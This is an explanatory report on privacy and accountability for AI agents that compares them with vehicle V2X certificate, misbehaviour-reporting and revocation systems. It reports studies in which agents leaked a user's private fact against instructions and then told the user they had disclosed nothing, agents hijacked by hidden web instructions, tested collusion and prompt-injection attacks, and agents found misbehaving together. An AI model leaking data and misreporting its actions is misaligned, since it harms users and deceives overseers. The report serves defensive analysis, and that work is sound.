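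In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents 1,000 times each on flight booking, shopping and a discussion forum, and identified them almost perfectly from their behaviour. Some agents have odd habits, such as ChatGPT Agent's use of the Windows paste shortcut even when its browser reported a Mac. The classifier was less reliable on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training. When flight booking was the new task, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong identifications and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.999 to 0.63. Adding browser details such as screen size and fonts raised it to 0.97.

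Both studies identified the product, but neither tested whether a website can tell apart two customers of the same product. Kang and colleagues say that their method would treat two agents with identical software and decision-making as one. A popular agent could therefore make the traveller harder to recognise than if she had browsed herself, because it replaces most of her browsing habits with its own. Those habits are so distinctive that, in a study of 150,000 people that Kang and colleagues cite, users lost about 80% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session.

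This benefit depends partly on where the agent runs. Wang and colleagues found that agents on a provider's servers exposed details of the provider's machines to websites, while most agents on a user's computer exposed details of the user's screen and system. Local agents also use the user's home internet connection.

Text can also identify the product. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a classifier that could tell with 95.4% accuracy which of five language models had written a piece of code. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how someone who watches a person's encrypted traffic could work out which agents that person uses and from that infer personal traits.

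An agent's choices come closer to identifying the principal because they depend on what the agent knows about her. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed that a website can reconstruct much of a user's profile from the links an agent follows, with an F1 score of 0.80.

Memory makes this worse. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), an agent first read a private fact on one website, such as which subscription the user had. A second website offered an option for each possible answer, such as a help guide for each subscription, and a general option that worked equally well. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. Across six models, agents picked the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. Agents that had skipped the first website chose the general option 87.2% of the time.

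Telling the agent to be discreet is therefore weak protection. The agent gave the fact away in 56.7% of the sessions where it had noted in its memory that it mustn't share it. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, it then told the user that it had disclosed nothing. The websites were simple and artificial, so the rates may differ on real ones, but the comparison with agents that never saw the fact, and so couldn't leak it, is convincing.

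### From pseudonymous text to a person

The strongest evidence on matching by content comes from people's own writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

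In a second test, Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45% of these people. An older statistical method found 0.1%. A larger pool of candidates gave people only limited protection. At 90% precision, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

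The amount of text mattered much more. Lermen and colleagues split each film fan's Reddit posts into two profiles and tried to match the profiles by the films mentioned in them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, these people were probably easier to find than most, since someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide. An agent's message to a hotel is also much shorter than years of forum posts, and a language model chooses the words. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) adds measurements of writing style to a language model's judgment, a method that would work less well on such messages unless the agent passes on the traveller's own sentences. But Lermen and colleagues relied mainly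 on what people said, and an agent doesn't change the facts of a request. One request might not be enough to find the traveller, but a year of requests under one pseudonym could be.

### How many candidates remain

An anonymity set is the group of participants who could have taken an action, given what the observer knows. Suppose 100,000 agents are active and 1 in 1,000 asks for a step-free room. That request leaves about 100 candidates. If the observer also knows a second trait, equally rare and independent of the first, the expected number of other agents with both is 100,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1, so the traveller's agent is the only candidate about nine times out of ten.

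Traits are often related, which helps her. If the second trait is that the principal is recovering from surgery, perhaps one in five of those who want a step-free room share it, and 20 candidates remain instead of one. A larger pool of agents helps too, since two independent traits would leave about 100 candidates out of 100 million. But the hotels can start with only the agents that want a room in Lisbon for the same five nights, and there may be just a few hundred of those.

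An average also doesn't show how much the protection varies between drivers. In the registration data that Escher and colleagues used, 8,703 cars had the most common combination of length and width, while 99 cars each had a combination that no other car in Luxembourg shared. The same certificates would protect a driver in the first group fairly well but a driver in the second very little.

### Which of the 40 hotels could link her

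Suppose the agent runs on the traveller's laptop and uses an unlinkable credential at each hotel. It sends all 40 hotels the same message, with her dates, her price limit of €140, and her need for a step-free room after surgery. Three hotels use her card details to hold a room until she decides, and she stays at one of them.

| Signal | Hotels that could match it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
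| Network address | All 40 | A relay |
| Connection fingerprint and browser details | All 40, though other people may have the same ones | A standard browser on the provider's servers |
| Timing | All 40, if the requests go out together | Irregular delays |
| Task content | All 40 | Telling each hotel only what it needs |
| Writing style and the model's typical phrases | All 40, but they mostly point to the model | Forms instead of free text |
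| Memory of other dealings | Any hotel after the first | A fresh session for each hotel |
| Payment details | The three that hold a room | A separate payment token for each |
| Name and home address | The one where she stays, and any other that asks | Giving them only to that hotel |

A relay hides her network address but does nothing about the message itself, and its operator may see which hotels she contacts.

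The card number is the most certain link in the table, but only three hotels have it. A payment token is a substitute number that works for a single merchant, so using a different token at each hotel would stop the three from matching her payments, though her bank would still see them all. When an agent buys goods, the shops that ship to her can also match her purchases by delivery address. A collection point would at least hide where she lives.

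A fresh session stops the agent from carrying what it learned at one hotel to the next, which it needs to do to haggle. If the agent tells the second hotel that a rival offered €127, and the two hotels later compare records, the first can recognise its own offer. A separate program could collect the offers and give each session only a target price. The traveller would lose some bargaining power, because her agent could no longer say where the price came from.

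The biggest problem is the content of the agent's messages, which none of these three measures changes. Most of that content is unnecessary. The agent could ask all 40 hotels for their prices on her dates and compare them with her maximum price without revealing it. It could then ask only the six cheapest about step-free rooms, and never mention the surgery. Liang and colleagues propose a similar defence for browsing, in which the agent downloads a fixed selection of pages whatever the user wants and makes its choice privately. This defence cut the F1 score of their attack from 0.80 to 0.39.

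The agent could also send decoy requests about trips the traveller isn't planning. But these take up the hotels' capacity and count against any credential that limits requests, and a hotel could reasonably treat them as abuse.

### Whether the credentials are still worth having

Unlinkable credentials can still protect the traveller if hotels can recognise her from her request, but they protect her less. In the Luxembourg results, one permanent certificate per car would have let the attacker link every sighting without error, whereas with changing certificates and no measurements to go on, at least 88% of the attacker's links were wrong. Two leftover measurements undid much of that protection.

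A shared key is also the cheapest way to link records. Two hotels can use it to match every guest at once with a simple database search, even years later. Inference from content costs more and produces errors. The search that Lermen and colleagues ran cost $1 to $4 a person. A stalker with one target could afford that, but a hotel chain with a million guests would pay millions of dollars and still misidentify or miss many of them. The price will probably fall, and an advertiser can tolerate errors that a court couldn't. Unlinkable credentials therefore protect much better against routine bulk matching than against someone looking for one particular person.

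Unlinkable credentials have to come first. If the traveller's agent shows the same key to every hotel, the hotels can combine what it tells each of them, so it gains almost nothing by withholding her surgery. But an agent with perfect credentials is not much better off if it tells all 40 hotels her whole story.

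## Misbehaviour: detection and reporting

A participant with a valid credential can still send false messages, and the vehicle system relies on other cars to notice. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) defines misbehaviour as behaviour by one device that prevents another from getting an accurate picture of its surroundings, whether or not it is intentional. A car with a faulty position sensor misbehaves just as one reprogrammed by an attacker does, because the driver behind gets the same false warning. The definition also covers jamming the radio channel and requesting something the sender isn't entitled to, as when a private car poses as an emergency vehicle to get a green light.

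A message with an invalid credential is easier to handle than a false message with a valid one, because the receiver can discard it as soon as it finds that the signature is wrong or the certificate has expired. *Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications* (Henry, 2019) includes messages with invalid credentials among those a car might report. But a failed signature is poor evidence against the certificate's owner, since anyone can copy a certificate and attach it to an invented message.

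Misbehaviour reporting isn't designed for harm that involves no false message. A driver who tailgates while broadcasting her exact position doesn't misbehave in this sense, and neither does a hotel's agent that openly triples its price during a festival, though traffic police or a consumer regulator may object.

### From a false position to a report

Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its position three metres too far to the left, which puts it in the path of oncoming traffic. Drivers coming the other way get warnings of a collision that never happens. Their cars can run a few simple checks on what they receive:

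- **Range.** A message can't have come from five kilometres away if the radio reaches less than one.
- **Speed.** A car that reports 50 km/h can't cover 100 metres in a second.
- **Overlap.** Two cars can't occupy the same piece of road, though this check alone doesn't show which of them sent the false position.

*VeReMi* (2018) introduced a public set of simulated messages for testing detectors. It found that a range check and a speed check catch different attacks, so a car that runs both catches more.

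A car that detects a suspicious message can ignore it, and can also store the evidence and write a report. Henry describes the report format that US test sites used. A report names the type of misbehaviour and contains one to three sets of evidence. Each set lists up to ten suspect vehicles with their signed messages. It also includes up to ten messages that the reporter sent at the time, and any number of messages from neighbouring cars that might support the accusation. The signatures prevent the reporter from inventing the suspects' messages. To save bandwidth, cars attach their full certificate to only some messages, and a report needs messages that include it.

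The car encrypts the report for the misbehaviour authority, the body that collects reports and decides who misbehaved. It sends the report through the proxy that hides the car's network address and then through the registration authority, which can't read the report. Each report shows where the car was, so a series of its reports in order could reveal its route. The registration authority therefore shuffles together reports from many cars before passing them on.

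All of this requires a connection. Henry points out that the design assumes a car may be offline for up to three years, yet depends on cars to deliver reports and collect the results.

### Do two certificates belong to one car?

One report may be the result of a brief sensor error. Ten reports about the same car are more serious, but the car changes certificates, so they may name ten different ones. The misbehaviour authority first groups reports by place or by distinctive features in the messages. It can then test whether two certificates belong together:

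1. It sends the certificate authority a signed request with the linkage value from each certificate. This is the number to which the two linkage authorities each contributed half.
2. The certificate authority looks up the encrypted halves and returns them.
3. The misbehaviour authority sends one linkage authority the two halves that came from it, and asks whether they belong to the same device.
4. The linkage authority answers yes or no.

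The misbehaviour authority doesn't learn whose car it is or which other certificates the car has. But if it could ask unlimited questions, it could combine the answers to learn more. Suppose it had one certificate that a receiver recorded outside a driver's home and 1,000 that another recorded near a clinic in the same week. It would need at most 1,000 questions to find out whether she had been there.

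Brecht and colleagues therefore "strongly recommend", but do not require, that the other authorities demand proof of authorisation for each request, limit the number of requests and the information they return, and keep logs for regular audits. They also say that what the linkage authorities should be allowed to reveal, and when, is an open research question.

### How well detectors work

Most recent detectors use machine learning, and researchers usually test them on the VeReMi dataset or its successors. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) reports using a version with 19 types of misbehaviour, in which 30% of the vehicles misbehave.

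Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, trained a detector by rewarding correct verdicts and penalising mistakes, with a larger penalty for a missed attack than for a false alarm. They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Because real cars lose data to faulty sensors, lost packets and obstacles, they also tested both methods after deleting 20% of the values at random. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

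| False data | New detector, all data | XGBoost, all data | New detector, 20% missing | XGBoost, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position repeated | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position off by a fixed amount | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random positions | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speeds | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| True data sent late | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The new detector does better in most rows, but it did much worse against an attacker who adapts. Sedar and Kalalas simulated one who fills natural gaps in the data with carefully chosen false values. This attacker evaded the new detector in 58% to 78% of attempts, depending on how the gaps arose, but evaded XGBoost in at most 35%. The new detector's overall accuracy stayed around 90%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

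Another weakness, according to Kalogiannis, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2026) in *PAMPOS*, is that detectors trained on labelled examples of attacks can't counter new kinds. Their detector learns only from normal driving and flags any departure from it, so it may also flag an honest driver who swerves to avoid a dog. Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Physics joins AI*, combine a learned detector with a separate check on whether a message is physically plausible, which they say helps to distinguish faults from attacks.

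Older detection scores may also be too high. Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026), in *VeReMi NextGen*, built a new dataset on a model of traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, with 15 types of attack, six of them new. Detectors are trained on one part of the road network and tested on another. Hermann and colleagues found these attacks harder to detect than those in the previous version. A detection score doesn't show which missed attacks would cause an accident. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that a widely used simulation framework evaluates detection and reporting but not how the receiving vehicles move.

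### Standards for reports, few rules for decisions

The report format is now fairly settled. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies one for the American system, and ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) specifies one for the European. Manufacturers have also moved beyond simulation. IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes misbehaviour detection that the French research institute developed with partners including Ampere, Renault's electric-car company.

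The rules for acting on a report are less developed. Henry wrote in 2019 that nobody had defined how the authority should decide whether a set of reports amounts to misbehaviour. In 2024, 5GAA reported that the systems being deployed still had no agreed conditions for choosing a remedy, and warned that outcomes could be unfair as a result. In Europe, the certificate policy leaves the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release, according to the ETSI standard of January 2026. A European carmaker can build a car that sends a correctly formatted report, but the policy doesn't yet specify what the recipient must do with it.

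### What agents have instead of physics

Cars can check a message against the laws of motion. The nearest equivalent for agents is to compare an agent's signed statement with statements it signed elsewhere, or with later events.

Two signed messages that contradict each other are the strongest evidence of misbehaviour. If a hotel's agent signs messages promising two travellers the same room for the same nights, anyone who sees both messages can tell that something is wrong without trusting either traveller. But each traveller has only one of the messages and doesn't know that the other exists.

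Other complaints need a record from outside the conversation:

| Complaint | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel promised one room to two guests | Both signed promises | Whether it was fraud or a software fault |
| The hotel charged more than it agreed | The signed offer and the card statement | Whether the guest ordered extras |
| The guest's payment failed | The payment provider's record | Whether the agent or the bank caused it |
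| The agent falsely claimed a company rate | The signed request and the employer's answer | Whether someone had hijacked the agent |
| The room wasn't step-free | The guest's account, perhaps with photographs | Nearly everything |

Signed receipts can fill some of the gaps. The hotel's agent could sign for the deposit when it arrives, and the traveller's agent could sign for the room key. But one side has to act first, and the other can then withhold its receipt. A missing receipt doesn't prove much, since the traveller may never have turned up.

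Agents also need to sign their individual messages. The encryption on an ordinary web connection uses keys that both sides have, so either could have made up any line in a saved transcript. A hotel that only kept a log of its chat with the traveller's agent couldn't prove to an outsider what the agent wrote.

Agents also have fewer witnesses than cars. Several nearby receivers can confirm that a car's broadcast was false, while an agent's message usually reaches one counterparty. A complaint therefore needs support from other dealings, and someone has to establish that they involved the same agent. If agents had certificates from a split issuer like the one for cars, a misbehaviour authority could ask the same yes-or-no question. No linkage authority can answer it with the anonymous credentials that several 2026 drafts propose, so each hotel knows only how the agent behaved there.

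### Testing checks on agents

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a set of checks for agents from different organisations and measured which attacks it stops. Their tests, from November 2026, simulated eight organisations with university offices such as admissions, financial aid and the registrar, each run by an agent. The attack tests used two of the organisations. They ran 75 trials for most of the 14 attacks, using five language models, five wordings and three repetitions. A panel of models judged whether the attack had been stopped.

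ATI runs outside the agent's model. It first checks the caller's signature and certificate, then compares the agent's model, tools and basic instructions with approved versions. Finally, it applies fixed rules each time an agent reads or writes data. One rule forbids changing a record at another organisation's request. With all these checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, and normal tasks succeeded about as often as before.

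The checks worked best on attacks that a simple rule can describe. They stopped every attempt to secretly replace the agent's model, which nothing had stopped before because the new model did its job. They also stopped 75% of replayed transactions, up from 15% without them. The rest got through partly because the rule checks the transaction number, which some models left out of the record.

The figure for collusion hardly changed, from 31% to 32%. In this attack, a single request collects a student's financial data from one office and her grades from another, and combines them into one profile. Both offices are authorised to provide their part, and an honest task that needs both looks the same. ATI therefore lets the request through and flags it for later review. It flags the honest version too, so a flag alone doesn't prove misbehaviour.

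The overall improvement is probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Nguyen and Husain inferred some values for three attacks from how the checks work instead of running the trials. On the other 11 attacks, the share that was stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Scores for attacks that no check targeted still changed by 10 to 25 points, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. Four of the five judges were among the models tested, and all the tested models were old or small by late 2026. Prompt injection, at 51% before and 52% after, was as much of a problem as collusion.

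ATI also depends on who supplies the facts. In Nguyen and Husain's general-use version, the computer running the calling agent reports the agent's model and instructions, and a dishonest operator could falsify that report. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that many of one developer's agents had misbehaved together, which is a good reason not to make any developer the sole judge of its own agents.

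### Why most of the accused could be innocent

Suppose a marketplace screens 1,000,000 agents, and 0.1% of them misbehave. Its detector catches 99% of the misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, but a detector this accurate would be impressive.

| | Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 1,000 | 990 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Of the 10,980 agents that the detector flags, only 990 misbehaved. About 9% of the accused are guilty.

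On a dataset of 1,000,000 participants in which 30% misbehave, the same detector would flag 297,000 correctly and 7,000 wrongly, so nearly 98% of the accused would be guilty. Its F1 score would be 0.98, compared with 0.17 in the marketplace. A high score on VeReMi is therefore a poor guide to how many honest cars or agents an authority would accuse.

In the marketplace, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few cheats. A detector that caught all 1,000 cheats instead of 990 would catch only ten more. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false accusations, and about half of the accused would then be guilty.

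The marketplace could also require two separate alarms before it accuses anyone. If the detector's errors were independent, it would accuse about 980 guilty agents and 100 innocent ones. But errors often have a common cause. An agent that books 60 rooms for a school trip may look suspicious to every hotel it contacts, so a second alarm adds almost no evidence of guilt.

### False reports

Reporters can lie as well. Henry describes how one car can use its 20 valid certificates to frame another, by posing as 20 cars in some other place and sending 20 reports that the honest car is giving a false position. The misbehaviour authority therefore has to investigate reporters too, and check whether their certificates belong to the same car. Honest drivers who report lose some privacy as a result, and Henry worries that people who care about privacy will stop reporting.

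He suggests relying mainly on roadside equipment for reports, because a traffic light has only one valid certificate at a time and no privacy to protect. Similarly, a hotel loses little by disclosing that it dealt with a particular agent, while a traveller who reports a hotel reveals where she was and when. But if hotels filed most of the reports, the authority would learn much more about dishonest travellers than about dishonest hotels.

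For agents, the authority could require each report to include a receipt, signed by the accused, for a completed and paid transaction. A rival hotel would then have to make 20 real bookings to invent 20 unhappy guests. The authority could also count only one complaint per principal, however many agents the principal runs. These rules would exclude some genuine victims, such as a traveller who paid a deposit to a fake hotel and got no receipt.

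Penalties for false reports have a similar drawback. If a hotel risks its own credentials whenever the authority rejects its complaint, it will report only the clearest cases. It makes more sense to punish only reporters who demonstrably lied, for example by submitting a forged receipt.

### How much evidence, and who can appeal

5GAA argues that remedies should be applied fairly and in proportion to the damage. Sometimes the right response is to do nothing, because receivers can easily recognise and filter the bad data and the drawbacks of any action would outweigh its benefits.

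More serious consequences should require stronger evidence. A hotel that suspects an agent can ask for payment in advance after a single alarm. Barring the agent from every hotel in the marketplace should require much more, such as two contradictory signed promises or a conclusive payment record. A detector's score alone shouldn't be enough, because nine out of ten accusations could be false.

In the Lisbon dispute, the hotel could submit the signed request for the company rate and the employer's statement that the traveller doesn't work there. Together they would show that her agent made a false claim, but not whether she told it to or a web page with hidden instructions had hijacked it. Because misbehaviour includes faults, the authority could have the agent repaired or suspended without deciding that question. Someone else would have to decide who was to blame and who should pay.

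An accused person can appeal even if nobody knows her name. The traveller's agent can sign the appeal with the private key for the accused certificate, which proves that the appeal comes from the certificate's holder. She also has to find out about the accusation. In a system like the one for cars, the registration authority knows who requested the certificate, so it could forward a notice to her without telling the misbehaviour authority who she is. In the design by Brecht and colleagues, a central manager sets guidelines for reviewing revocation requests fairly. Reviews are best held before revocation, because a revoked car has to repeat its initial set-up.

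If a human reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 10,980 flagged agents, reviewing them all would take about 5,500 hours, or roughly three people's work for a year. A marketplace that screened its agents daily and flagged as many each time would need more than 1,000 reviewers.

### When the evidence is a conversation

A car's report contains positions and speeds, including those of nearby cars that did nothing wrong, while an agent's report may contain a conversation. To prove that the traveller's agent claimed a company rate, the hotel might hand over everything the agent wrote, including that the traveller was recovering from surgery.

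Signing each message separately would let the hotel submit only the one that contains the claim. But a single message can mislead, since the agent might have written "assume she works for this company" while asking about prices in general. If every message also includes a hash of the previous one, the authority can tell that something came earlier and ask for it, and neither side can substitute a different text. Each message should also contain a random number, so that nobody can recover a short message, such as "step-free room, please", from its hash by trying likely texts.

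ATI's logs work similarly. They record which agent acted, when, and with which model and tool, but store only a hash of the details. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the records can still expose who deals with whom. An entry showing that the traveller's agent contacted a surgical clinic would reveal most of what she wanted to keep private.

Reports should be encrypted for the misbehaviour authority, as they are in the vehicle system, so that intermediaries can't read them. The authority can still read them, so it would need a fixed deadline for deleting closed cases. Otherwise its archive would gradually become a record of what thousands of people had asked their agents to do.

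## Revocation: shutting out a misbehaving participant

Revocation cancels a participant's credentials before they expire, so that others stop accepting them. If an authority decides that the traveller's agent cheated the hotel in Lisbon, revocation should keep it out of the other 39 hotels too. Several other measures look similar but leave gaps:

| Measure | Who acts | What the agent can still do |
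|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody | Everything, until the date passes |
| Refusing new credentials | The issuer | Use the credentials it already has |
| A block by one hotel | That hotel | Deal with the other 39 |
| Stopping the agent | Its operator | Nothing, but a copy with the same key can carry on |
| Revocation | An authority and every counterparty | Send messages that others reject |

Revocation depends on counterparties that check. A hotel that never looks at the list of revoked credentials will go on serving the agent.

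If each participant has one certificate, the authority only has to add its number to a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of credentials that others must no longer accept. But a car in the vehicle system has thousands of certificates, and the misbehaviour authority may have seen only one of them. The SCMS splits up the issuing work so that no organisation knows which certificates belong to the same car. The authority therefore has to revoke the car's other certificates without knowing which they are, and without letting anyone identify the certificates of honest cars.

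### Linkage values

The SCMS solves this with a linkage value, a 9-byte number in each pseudonym certificate. A car's linkage values look random and unrelated, but anyone who has two secret seeds can calculate them all. Two linkage authorities, here A and B, create the values with the certificate authority:

1. A picks a random 16-byte seed for the car, *s*(0). For each week *i*, it hashes the previous seed together with its own ID: *s*(*i*) = *H*(A, *s*(*i* − 1)). B does the same with a seed of its own, *t*(0).
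2. For certificate number *j* in week *i*, A uses *s*(*i*) as a key to scramble its ID and *j* into a 9-byte number, *a*(*i*, *j*). B uses *t*(*i*) to make *b*(*i*, *j*).
3. The certificate authority combines the two halves with XOR, which writes a 1 wherever two binary numbers differ and a 0 wherever they match. The linkage value is *a*(*i*, *j*) ⊕ *b*(*i*, *j*).

If A's half is 1011 and B's is 0110, for example, the certificate contains 1101. Neither A nor B can recognise the car on the road, because each knows only its own half, which the other half could have turned into any four-bit value.

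The hash function is easy to calculate forwards but practically impossible to reverse. If the misbehaviour authority publishes *s*(30) and *t*(30), anyone can calculate the seeds for every week from 31 onwards, and from them the car's linkage values. But they can't work back to week 29, so the car's earlier journeys stay private.

Two cars could get the same linkage value by chance, and revoking one would then block a certificate of the other. Brecht and colleagues estimate about one such match a year among 250 million cars. If fewer than 1% of cars are revoked, a match would block an honest driver's certificate less than once a century across the whole fleet.

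### Revoking a car in six steps

1. The misbehaviour authority receives reports that contain a suspicious certificate.
2. It investigates and decides to revoke the car.
3. It sends the certificate's linkage value to the certificate authority, which returns a hash of the original request for that certificate and the address of the registration authority that sent it.
4. It sends the hash to the registration authority, which finds the enrolment certificate behind the request and adds it to an internal blocklist, so that the car gets no new certificates. The registration authority doesn't reveal the enrolment certificate. It returns two encrypted identifiers, one for each linkage authority's chain of seeds.
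5. It sends each identifier to the linkage authority that created it, and each linkage authority returns its seed for the current week.
6. It adds the two seeds to the CRL, signs the list and publishes it.

The misbehaviour authority can't revoke a car's certificates without the certificate authority, the registration authority and both linkage authorities, and even afterwards it doesn't know whose car it is.

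Every other car then calculates the revoked car's 20 linkage values for the week and rejects any message that carries one. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues object in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* that linkage values significantly delay the decision to accept a message. A car could avoid most of this delay by calculating the values once a week and storing them in a table. For 10,000 revoked cars, the table would have 200,000 values and take up 1.8 MB.

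### The size of the list

A car with three years' supply has 3 × 52 × 20 = 3,120 certificates. An ordinary CRL in this system identifies each certificate by a hash of about 8 bytes, so listing them all would take about 25 KB. A linkage list needs only 40 bytes per car, for two 16-byte seeds and two 4-byte IDs. For 10,000 revoked cars, the ordinary list would take 250 MB and the linkage list 400 KB.

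Brecht and colleagues expect every carmaker to provide storage for at least 10,000 entries from the revocation list, enough to cover one car in 30,000 in a system of 300 million. If 1% of cars were on the list, it would have 3 million entries and take up 120 MB. Cars with little storage would have to keep the entries that matter most to them, such as those for nearby cars or for keys that have leaked to the public. The designers hadn't settled how to mark such entries.

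The list also has to reach cars that are often offline, and a car that hasn't received it continues to trust the revoked car. Roadside equipment, mobile networks and satellite radio could all deliver the list, and cars could share it with one another as they drive past. In a simulation that Brecht and colleagues cite, a single roadside unit was enough to spread a list through the Zurich area within a few hours. The radio channel carries only about 6 megabits a second, so a 400 KB list would occupy it for about half a second and a 120 MB list for nearly three minutes. Safety messages need the same radio band.

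### What revocation does to the driver

The published seeds let everyone, including people who want to track the revoked car, recognise its certificates. If the car keeps transmitting, anyone with receivers can follow it from one certificate to the next until they run out, which could take three years. Trabucco and Ferretti's *Pseudorandom pseudonym implicit certificates for network-efficient V2X communications* describes this as the accepted trade-off, in which vehicles are anonymous only "as long as they behave honestly". But misbehaviour includes faults, so a driver with a broken position sensor also loses her privacy, as does a driver framed by false reports from other cars.

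Revocation also exposes which certificates the car used in the past few days. Each seed covers a whole week, so a list published on Friday identifies the certificates the car has used since the start of that week, and an eavesdropper may have recorded them.

Brecht and colleagues say there is currently no way to undo a revocation. Removing the entry from the list wouldn't restore the driver's privacy, because anyone who had saved the seeds could still track her. Someone has to wipe the car's radio unit and set it up again in a secure environment. Until then, an honest car could best protect its driver by checking whether the listed values match its own certificates and stopping transmission if they do. Other cars would no longer warn their drivers about a collision with her, but nobody could use the seeds to follow her.

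### Vehicle schemes that avoid the list

Verheul, Hicks and Garcia propose withholding activation codes from a misbehaving car instead of warning all the other cars. In *IFAL* ("Issue First Activate Later"), a car receives a lifetime supply of certificates at the start but can't use them without these codes, each of which covers one period. The car's security chip has a private key *a* and a public key *A* = *aG*. For each certificate, the issuer derives a multiplier *m* from that period's code and puts the public key *mA* in the certificate. The matching private key is *ma*. The car has *a* from the start but can't calculate *m* until the code arrives.

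A code is 128 bits long, and with its label it fits in 28 characters. The car can receive it by text message, or a mechanic can type it in during a service. Verheul and colleagues calculate that sending one day's supply of five-minute certificates would take 308 text messages. The issuer removes a misbehaving car by sending it no more codes, and the car can then keep taking part for at most one period. Nobody publishes anything that strangers could use to track the car. But the issuer creates the car's whole supply under one reference number, so it can link all the certificates to one another, which no single organisation in the SCMS can do.

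Scopelliti and colleagues build on another idea, self-revocation. A secure chip in each car holds the keys, and the authority broadcasts an order that names one pseudonym of a misbehaving car. The chip with that pseudonym deletes all its keys, so no authority has to find out which car misbehaved or which other pseudonyms it has.

A hacked car could keep the revocation order from reaching its own chip. Earlier designs therefore had the chip delete its keys if regular signals from the authority stopped, but an attacker could let these signals through and drop only the orders. Those designs also assumed that the chip had access to a trusted clock, which current secure chips don't have. In the scheme by Scopelliti and colleagues, the chip gets its time from the infrastructure instead. They used an automated prover to verify that revocation takes effect within a fixed maximum time even if the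 attacker drops or delays orders. This guarantee depends on the chip keeping its keys secret, because someone who extracts them can still use them after the chip deletes its own copy.

Trabucco and Ferretti's 2026 scheme keeps the published list but removes the linkage value from messages. A car's certificates form a chain, so publishing one master certificate lets other cars derive the rest. This saves 66 bits a message. With 100 cars in range, each sending ten messages a second, it would free about 66 kilobits a second, or roughly 1% of the channel. The loss of privacy is large for such a small saving, because the scheme has no separate linkage authorities and a single certificate authority can link all of a car's certificates. Trabucco and Ferretti leave a version with several authorities to future work.

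| Scheme | What shuts the car out | How long it can continue | Who can link its certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCMS | Two published seeds | Until each receiver has the list | Colluding organisations, and everyone after revocation |
| IFAL | No more activation codes | At most one period | The issuer |
| Self-revocation | Its own chip deletes the keys | A fixed maximum time | Depends on how it gets certificates |
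| Trabucco and Ferretti | A published master certificate | Until each receiver has it | The issuer, and everyone after revocation |

IFAL suits agents best because it needs no public list and an agent can fetch a code instantly. Self-revocation is the least suitable, since agents often keep their keys in software, where anyone with access can copy them.

### Revoking an anonymous credential

An anonymous credential never shows the same number twice, so a verifier such as a hotel has nothing to look up in a revocation list. An accumulator solves this by combining the numbers of all valid credentials into one published value. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) credits Camenisch and Lysyanskaya with the version that issuers can update.

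In a toy accumulator modulo 55, the issuer gives three agents the numbers 3, 11 and 13. It publishes 2 to the power 3 × 11 × 13, which is 17 modulo 55. The agent with the number 3 gets a witness, which is 2 to the power 11 × 13, or 8. The witness is valid because 8³ is 17 modulo 55. To revoke the agent with the number 11, the issuer publishes a new value, 2 to the power 3 × 13, which is 28. The agent with the number 3 updates its witness to 2¹³, or 52, which is valid because 52³ is 28. The revoked agent would need a number whose 11th power is 28. It could find one by trial and error modulo 55, but not with a modulus of more than 600 digits whose factors only the issuer knows.

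The agent proves in zero knowledge that it has a number and a witness that fit the published value. It shows neither, so the hotel learns only that the credential is still valid. Every revocation changes the value, so all the other agents have to update their witnesses. Deochake objects that these updates require a network connection, which is a serious problem for cars but a small one for most agents.

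A more basic limitation of the accumulator is that the issuer has to know which number to remove. The issuer knows this if the traveller reports a stolen credential, but not if a hotel complains about an anonymous visitor, unless someone can trace the visit.

An anonymous blocklist removes the need for tracing. At each visit, the agent picks a random curve point *B* and sends the hotel *B* and *T* = *sB*, where *s* is the secret in its credential. If the agent cheats, the hotel puts *B* and *T* on a list. Every later visitor must prove, without revealing its own secret, that its secret times *B* doesn't equal *T*. The cheat can't prove this, so the hotel turns it away. Nobody learns who it is, and its earlier visits remain unlinkable because each used a different *B*, so it keeps much more privacy than a driver on the SCMS list.

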